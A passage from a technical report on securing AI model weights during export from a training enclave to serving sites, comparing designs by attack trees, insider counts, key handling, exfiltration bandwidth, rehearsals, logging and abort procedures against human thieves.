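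If the training site failed, an encrypted archive copy elsewhere would preserve the weights but would not keep the service running. The developer would still need thousands of suitable chips in a protected building, and preparing one in an emergency would tempt it to accept weaker rules. A more careful developer would prepare a second enclave in advance, which would mean exporting the model after all, though only to one equally protected site.

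### More people and software near the weights

Serving a model to the public requires engineers on call, technicians to replace failed parts, and software for accounts, billing and filtering harmful requests. Most of this software can run outside the enclave, but the program that runs the model has to stay inside, and the technicians who repair its machines have to work there.

Specialists disagree about how much these extra people matter. Some whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 report thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary. A technician can repair a machine without access to readable weights, but the repair still gives them a chance to tamper with the hardware.

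Public serving also conflicts with how a highly secure site operates. At SL5, RAND would put security ahead of availability, even if this meant forbidding staff to connect an outside device to fix a critical fault. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a design exercise for an AI data center that could withstand attacks by a state. The chosen design has a service that tolerates delays and interruptions, fixed software without networking, and as few people on site as possible. A company could run its own research that way, but most paying customers expect a service that is always available and often updated.

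Requests need screening too. Thiergart and colleagues require a person to review any outside data that the automatic filter flags and decide whether to admit it. A delay of several hours is acceptable for training data, but not for a customer's question. A public service would therefore have to reject flagged requests automatically, and would sometimes reject harmless ones.

### Exporting only a smaller model

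A developer can avoid many of these drawbacks by keeping its strongest model inside the enclave for its own research and exporting a smaller one. It can train the smaller model on the larger one's answers, which is called distillation. If it does this inside the enclave, the answers don't have to leave. Distilling outside might require exporting 10 billion tokens of answers, or 40 GB, which fits within RAND's monthly limit. But Thiergart and colleagues include a protected model's outputs among the things to protect, because a thief could use them for distillation too.

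Customers could still get some help from the strongest model. Suppose the exported model handles 99 percent of a million streams and passes the hardest 1 percent to the enclave. Those 10,000 streams take 16 Mbit/s as plain text, enough to copy 1 TB in about six days. At 1.7 bits per token, they take 0.85 Mbit/s, and copying the model would take 109 days, about as long as with the ten-question method. Customers with hard requests would get the large model's full answers. The developer would have to limit how many requests go to the enclave, or an attacker could flood it with difficult ones.

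The smaller model is easier to steal. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, would take over three years to exfiltrate at 5 kbit/s and six and a half days at 1 Mbit/s. The smaller model therefore needs the same encryption, key service and protected hardware as any other export.

A thief who stole the smaller model would get its abilities and might also learn how the developer builds its models. RAND estimated in 2026 that better algorithms have roughly tripled effective computing power each year, and warned that leaked insights could save a rival years of work. The stolen file would reveal the number and size of the layers and perhaps other design choices, but not the training code or data. If the larger model has a secret design, the developer should give the smaller one a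 more ordinary design, even if it runs less efficiently.

The developer should also train the smaller model separately instead of making it by cutting parts out of the larger one. If the two shared weights, a thief who already had the smaller model would need to copy less of the larger one.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to whether it is safe to export. Developers keep improving small models, so next year's small model may have the capabilities that make this year's largest one dangerous. Thiergart and colleagues instead base protection on capability thresholds, which each company sets for itself. A company whose rivals sell their best models has a financial reason to set its threshold high. If the theft of even the smaller model would be too dangerous, exporting it instead of the larger one doesn't solve the problem.

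## What an attacker must compromise in each design

Developers can compare ways of serving a model by counting the people, machines or companies a thief would have to compromise to get weights that run. The comparison below is original analysis, and its probabilities are illustrative. It covers four designs:

- **A, cloud keys:** the developer stores an encrypted copy with a cloud provider, whose key service holds the wrapping key.
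- **B, developer's keys:** the developer runs the key service, three of five custodians must sign any change to its policy, and only attested hardware receives the data key. The serving sites are ordinary data centers with fast connections.
- **C, isolated site:** as in B, but the serving site has the training enclave's protections, including an outbound cap. The wrapped data key travels separately, after the drives have arrived.
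- **D, training site:** the developer serves the model where it was trained.

NVIDIA's reference design for customers' premises is closest to B, and RAND's secure inference data center could be the serving site in C.

### Counting with an attack tree

Security engineers use attack trees to work out what an attacker must compromise. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. If any one branch is enough, the attacker picks the cheapest, and if all are needed, their costs add up.

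In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the attacker would then spend $60,000 on another method, presumably hiring thugs, so the cheapest attack would cost only $40,000 more. Schneier also found that longer encryption keys hardly improved the security of an email program, because attackers had much easier ways to read the messages. Likewise, a longer key would hardly improve the security of weights encrypted with a 256-bit key, because attackers have much easier ways to get them.

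*How hard can it be?* (2024) defines a minimal attack as a set of steps that succeeds but would fail if the attacker skipped any step. In one real hacking campaign, it identifies three minimal attacks for getting into the network. Two used a single software flaw each, and the third took two steps. Minimal attacks with few steps are the main threats, and a system with many minimal attacks may be especially vulnerable. Safety engineers analyze accidents in the same way, as in an example from *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) that combines a fire with a locked door.

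The count also depends on what the attacker has at the start. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls the storage that holds the encrypted weights and every machine outside the TEE. That assumption is sensible for designs A and B, but in C and D the attacker first has to get into an isolated site.

### The smallest successful attack

| | A: cloud keys | B: developer's keys | C: isolated site | D: training site |
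|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copies outside the enclave | Cloud storage | Drives in transit, storage at each site | Drives in transit, storage inside the isolated site | None |
| Who controls the data key | The provider and anyone who can edit the policy | Three of five custodians, through the key service | Same as B | No key leaves the enclave |
| Where readable weights exist | Enclave, cloud servers | Enclave, TEEs at each site | Enclave, TEEs at the isolated site | Enclave |
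| Insiders a thief needs | One administrator | One technician who can tamper with a server | Two, because nobody works alone | Two, because nobody works alone |
| Suppliers the developer must trust | Cloud provider, chip makers | Chip makers | Chip makers, makers of the outbound cap | Chip makers, makers of the outbound cap |
| Smallest successful attack | One compromise: an administrator's account | One compromise: the serving program | Two compromises | Two compromises |

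Designs A and B can both fail after a single compromise, but the one needed in B is much harder to achieve. In A, an attacker with an administrator's login can edit the key policy and have the provider decrypt the weights. In B, the same edit requires three custodians. The attacker could instead look for a flaw in B's serving program, which holds the decrypted weights and answers requests from the internet. A serious flaw in that program would give the attacker both the weights and a fast way to send them out.

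In C, the same flaw exposes the weights, but the outbound cap makes them slow to steal. The thief also needs a way around the cap, such as a person who will carry out a drive. The thief could instead hide the 32-byte data key in an answer and use it to decrypt a copy of the drives made in transit. The site can prevent this by re-encrypting the weights under a new key on arrival and destroying the old key before accepting any requests.

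Design D has no drives to copy, so a leaked key is useless. A thief must compromise a machine in the enclave and find a way around the cap. If the developer stores an encrypted archive copy elsewhere, a thief who obtains that copy can decrypt it with a stolen key.

Designs C and D require two compromises only while their outbound channels are slow. A channel fast enough to serve a million users could transmit a 1 TB model in 83 minutes, so an attacker would need only one flaw in the serving program to steal the weights.

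### Single points that survive encryption

Encryption protects the weights only if the people and machines around it are trustworthy. An attacker who compromises any one of the following could obtain the weights in at least one of the designs. The last column lists controls that seem to add protection but do little against theft.

| Single point | Control that requires another independent compromise | Control that mostly repeats a check |
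|---|---|---|
| Whoever edits the key policy | Several custodians with different signing devices and managers | A second administrator who logs in through the same account system |
| Whoever signs the serving program | A separate team that reviews the source code and signs the result | A second signature on a hash supplied by the first signer |
| The build system | A second build with tools obtained separately | A second build on a copy of the same machine |
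| The chip maker's root key | The developer's own register of chip certificates | A second service that checks the same maker's signature |
| The machine that converts and encrypts the weights | A second machine that adds another layer of encryption | An identical machine that recomputes the hashes |

Requiring several custodians to sign the serving program can add less security than it seems to, because they can't tell from the program's hash what it does. If they all get the hash from the same release engineer, an attacker who controls that engineer gets every signature. At least one custodian should get the hash from people who reviewed the source code and built the program themselves.

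A second build catches malicious code inserted by one build machine, but not malicious code that both builds share. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that tools for building SGX programs were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Two teams that downloaded the same altered tool might then build identical malicious programs, and the comparison would pass. The same could happen if both teams started from one infected machine template. Comparing builds also can't reveal malicious source code, so the developer still needs the review.

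With a register of chips, an attacker who has the chip maker's root key would also have to alter the register or extract a key from a registered chip. The register should list each CPU together with its GPUs, so that an attacker can't combine attestations from different machines.

Recomputing the packaging machine's hashes doesn't prevent theft, because a compromised machine could produce the right files and still leak the data key. Encrypting the weights twice is a better control. The packaging machine encrypts them with one key, and a machine from another supplier, which never has the readable weights, encrypts the result with a second key. To read an intercepted copy, a thief who had compromised the packaging machine would also need the second key, which that machine never has. The second encryption adds 17 minutes for 1 TB.

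In B, an ordinary flaw in the serving program would expose the weights even if all five controls worked perfectly. The most reliable way to make an attacker need more than that flaw is to limit what the site can send out, as C does.

### How independent two checks are

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider it hard to justify a claim that two defenses fail independently, and say such claims are rarely correct. They give a formula for the chance that an attack gets past both:

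P(both miss) = Q₁ × Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two checks' average chances of missing an attack, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their chances of missing one particular attack. The covariance is positive if the checks tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

Suppose half of all attacks come from insiders and half from outsiders. One check misses 19 percent of insider attacks and 1 percent of outsider attacks, or 10 percent on average. Adding different second checks, each of which also misses 10 percent on average, gives these results:

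| Second check | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| Also weak against insiders | 1.8% |
| Independent of the first | 1% |
| Weak against outsiders instead | 0.19% |

The best second check is therefore strong where the first is weak. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity". If the custodians are good at spotting an unusual request but can't read code, the developer gains more from a code reviewer than from another custodian. Engineers who study common-cause failures also look for anything that two components share, such as their design, installation or maintenance.

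Adding people can also weaken a defense. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, argues that more security forces may produce less security. In an export, a custodian might sign without reading the manifest because four others will see it. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit. The same is true of custodians, and a developer can test whether they read what they sign by planting errors in rehearsal manifests.

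### Whether the export or the serving site is weaker

Serving sites are arguably the weaker part because they hold readable weights all year, while an export is brief and closely watched. It could also be argued that the export path is weaker, because it is a reusable way out of the training enclave, which also contains unreleased models and training code.

The sites are exposed to attack for far longer than the couriers are. A developer with ten sites and nine releases a year makes 90 courier trips of about 13 hours each, or 49 days in total. The ten sites together operate for 3,650 days a year, about 75 times as long. But an attacker can choose when to strike, and an hour in transit may be riskier than an hour in a guarded building.

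A better comparison uses the chance of theft per export, e, and the chance per site in a year, s. With E exports and n sites, and assuming independence, the yearly risks are:

exports: 1 − (1 − e)ᴱ  sites: 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

When the risks are small, these are close to E × e and n × s. Exports are therefore the weaker part if the number of exports per site, E ÷ n, is greater than s ÷ e. If e is 0.05 percent and s is 1 percent, the threshold is about 20 exports per site a year.

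A path that stays connected between exports adds a risk of its own. The table assumes that this is 5 percent a year.

| Sites | Exports a year | Path between exports | Risk from exporting | Risk at the sites | Weaker part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Removed | 0.4% | 1% | Site |
| 10 | 90 | Removed | 4.4% | 9.6% | Sites |
| 1 | 365 | Removed | 17% | 1% | Exports |
| 1 | 9 | Connected | 5.4% | 1% | Exports |
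| 10 | 90 | Connected | 9.2% | 9.6% | About equal |

These formulas suit a state that keeps trying all year. A thief with only one attempt would choose the most promising target, so attack trees rate an attack by its highest probability, as *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* notes.

If the developer exports a new model about every 40 days and has no permanent connection, the sites are probably weaker than the enclave. The argument about a reusable way out is stronger if the developer exports every day or leaves a fast link in place. Adding sites increases the risk at the sites. It also increases the risk at the enclave's boundary if each site needs its own delivery from the enclave, but not if the model leaves once and staff copy the encrypted file for every site.

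Physically removing the path between the training enclave and the serving sites is a small burden compared with the value of what it protects. The NIST catalog that Thiergart and colleagues build on lists disconnecting outside interfaces when they aren't needed as one way to prevent theft. Removing the path is worthwhile even if the serving sites are more likely to be breached than the enclave, because a thief at a serving site gets a released model, while a thief in the enclave may also get its successor.

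### A drive lost in transit

Suppose two couriers are carrying a drive to a serving site under design B, and it disappears at an airport. The drive contains 1 TB of encrypted weights, the signed manifest, and the data key, which is wrapped for that site. Whoever has the drive can't read the weights but can read the manifest, which gives the model's version, format, size and destination.

The developer should assume that somebody has copied the drive, and respond as follows:

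1. A custodian aborts the export, and the site's key service blocks its identifier.
2. The site destroys the wrapping key it created for this release, including the copy in any spare TEE. Nobody can then unwrap the data key on the lost drive.
3. Staff at the enclave confirm that the packaging machine erased the data key, and destroy any other copy.
4. Staff check the log of key releases. The files never reached the site, so no machine should have received this data key. If one did, the developer should treat the weights as stolen.
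5. The site creates a new wrapping key. The enclave encrypts the weights again with a new data key, and couriers set out with new drives.

The delivery arrives about a day late. The custodians can keep their signing keys, and the site can keep its keys for other models, because none of these were on the drive.

The response is harder if ten sites receive the same encrypted file. The drive may then contain the data key wrapped for all ten, and nine of them may already be serving the model. The developer can destroy the old data key and all ten wrapping keys without interrupting service only after each of those nine sites has re-encrypted its stored copy with a new key and every running machine has erased the old one. This is a practical reason to encrypt the weights separately for each site.

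Destroying the keys doesn't protect the weights if an attacker has already copied the data key from the packaging machine, if a forgotten backup contains the wrapping key, or if the data key was predictable. A future quantum computer might also unwrap the data key if the developer didn't wrap it with a quantum-resistant method. If the drive turns up, staff should destroy it without connecting it to anything. An unbroken seal would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that nobody had copied the drive.

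In design C, the wrapped key would still have been inside the enclave when the drive disappeared. Staff could destroy it there, and the thief would have no wrapped key to attack with a quantum computer. A developer using design B can take the same precaution with almost no extra effort by sending the wrapped key through the everyday channel after the drives arrive.

### Rehearsals with dummy files

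A team that has practiced will handle a lost drive better. Staff can rehearse by exporting a file the same size as the real weights. Random data is enough to test packing and transport. To test key release and loading as well, they can use the weights of a published model, which a thief could download anyway.

The most useful rehearsals include deliberate faults:

| Planted fault | Correct response |
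|---|---|
| A wrapped key for an extra destination | The custodians refuse to sign |
| One altered part | The site rejects the file |
| A broken seal | The site refuses the drive and the developer destroys the keys |
| A genuine but unregistered chip | The key service refuses to release the key |
| A courier who doesn't report on time | A custodian aborts the export |

Success in rehearsals is only limited evidence that a team will catch real attacks. If a team catches 20 planted faults out of 20, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the team misses fewer than about 14 percent of such faults. Real attackers will also try things the rehearsal's planners didn't think of.

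Thiergart and colleagues include NIST's requirement for exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out without authorization, but don't say how often to run them. Testers could place a dummy file in the enclave and try to send it out when no export is scheduled. That would test the cap and the alarms, which a rehearsal of an authorized export wouldn't.

An intruder could also use a rehearsal to steal the real weights by substituting them for the dummy file, and nobody could tell from the encrypted result. The safest solution is to rehearse on an identical packaging machine outside the enclave. If staff rehearse on the real path, they need the same custodians and hash checks as for a real export. Four rehearsals a year on the real path would increase the number of times it is open from 9 to 13.

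### Independent logs

The key service's own log is not enough to reveal a theft, because an attacker who controls the service may be able to leave entries out. The developer can compare records from separate systems, run by different people:

- The enclave's boundary device counts the bytes that leave. One export of a 1 TB model should add about 1 TB.
- The custody record shows who had each drive, and when.
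- The key service records every key it releases.
- The serving site records every machine that starts the model.

A second terabyte in the byte count, or a key release that matches no machine, would reveal a problem. A stolen data key could still go unnoticed because it is so small.

Thiergart and colleagues require tamper-evident logging of attestation checks, which can be done, for example, by including the hash of the previous entry in each new one. An attacker who changes an old entry then has to change all the later ones too, and the last hash will no longer match a copy stored elsewhere. This protects entries already in the log, but a compromised machine can still write false ones.

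### Who can abort an export

An export should need approval from several custodians, but any one of them should be able to stop it. NIST warns that requiring two people to approve an action can be risky when safety depends on an immediate response. A missing drive or a link that stays open too long needs an immediate response.

The disadvantage is that an attacker needs to compromise only one custodian to block an export. With the 5 percent risk per custodian assumed earlier, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of the five is compromised, and a 0.12 percent chance that at least three are, which is the number needed to approve an export. The developer should accept more false alarms because a false alarm usually delays an export by a day, while a wrong approval can lose the model permanently.

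Before the export starts, the developer should write down the conditions for aborting it, because a launch date makes it tempting to explain away a mismatched hash or a late courier. It also helps if at least one custodian reports to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. Restarting after an abort should require all the approvals again.

Aborting the export fully protects the weights only if it happens before the serving site unwraps the data key. After that, a thief may already have copied readable weights. The last check of the seals, hashes and logs should therefore come immediately before the key release, and a custodian who has doubts should stop the export then.
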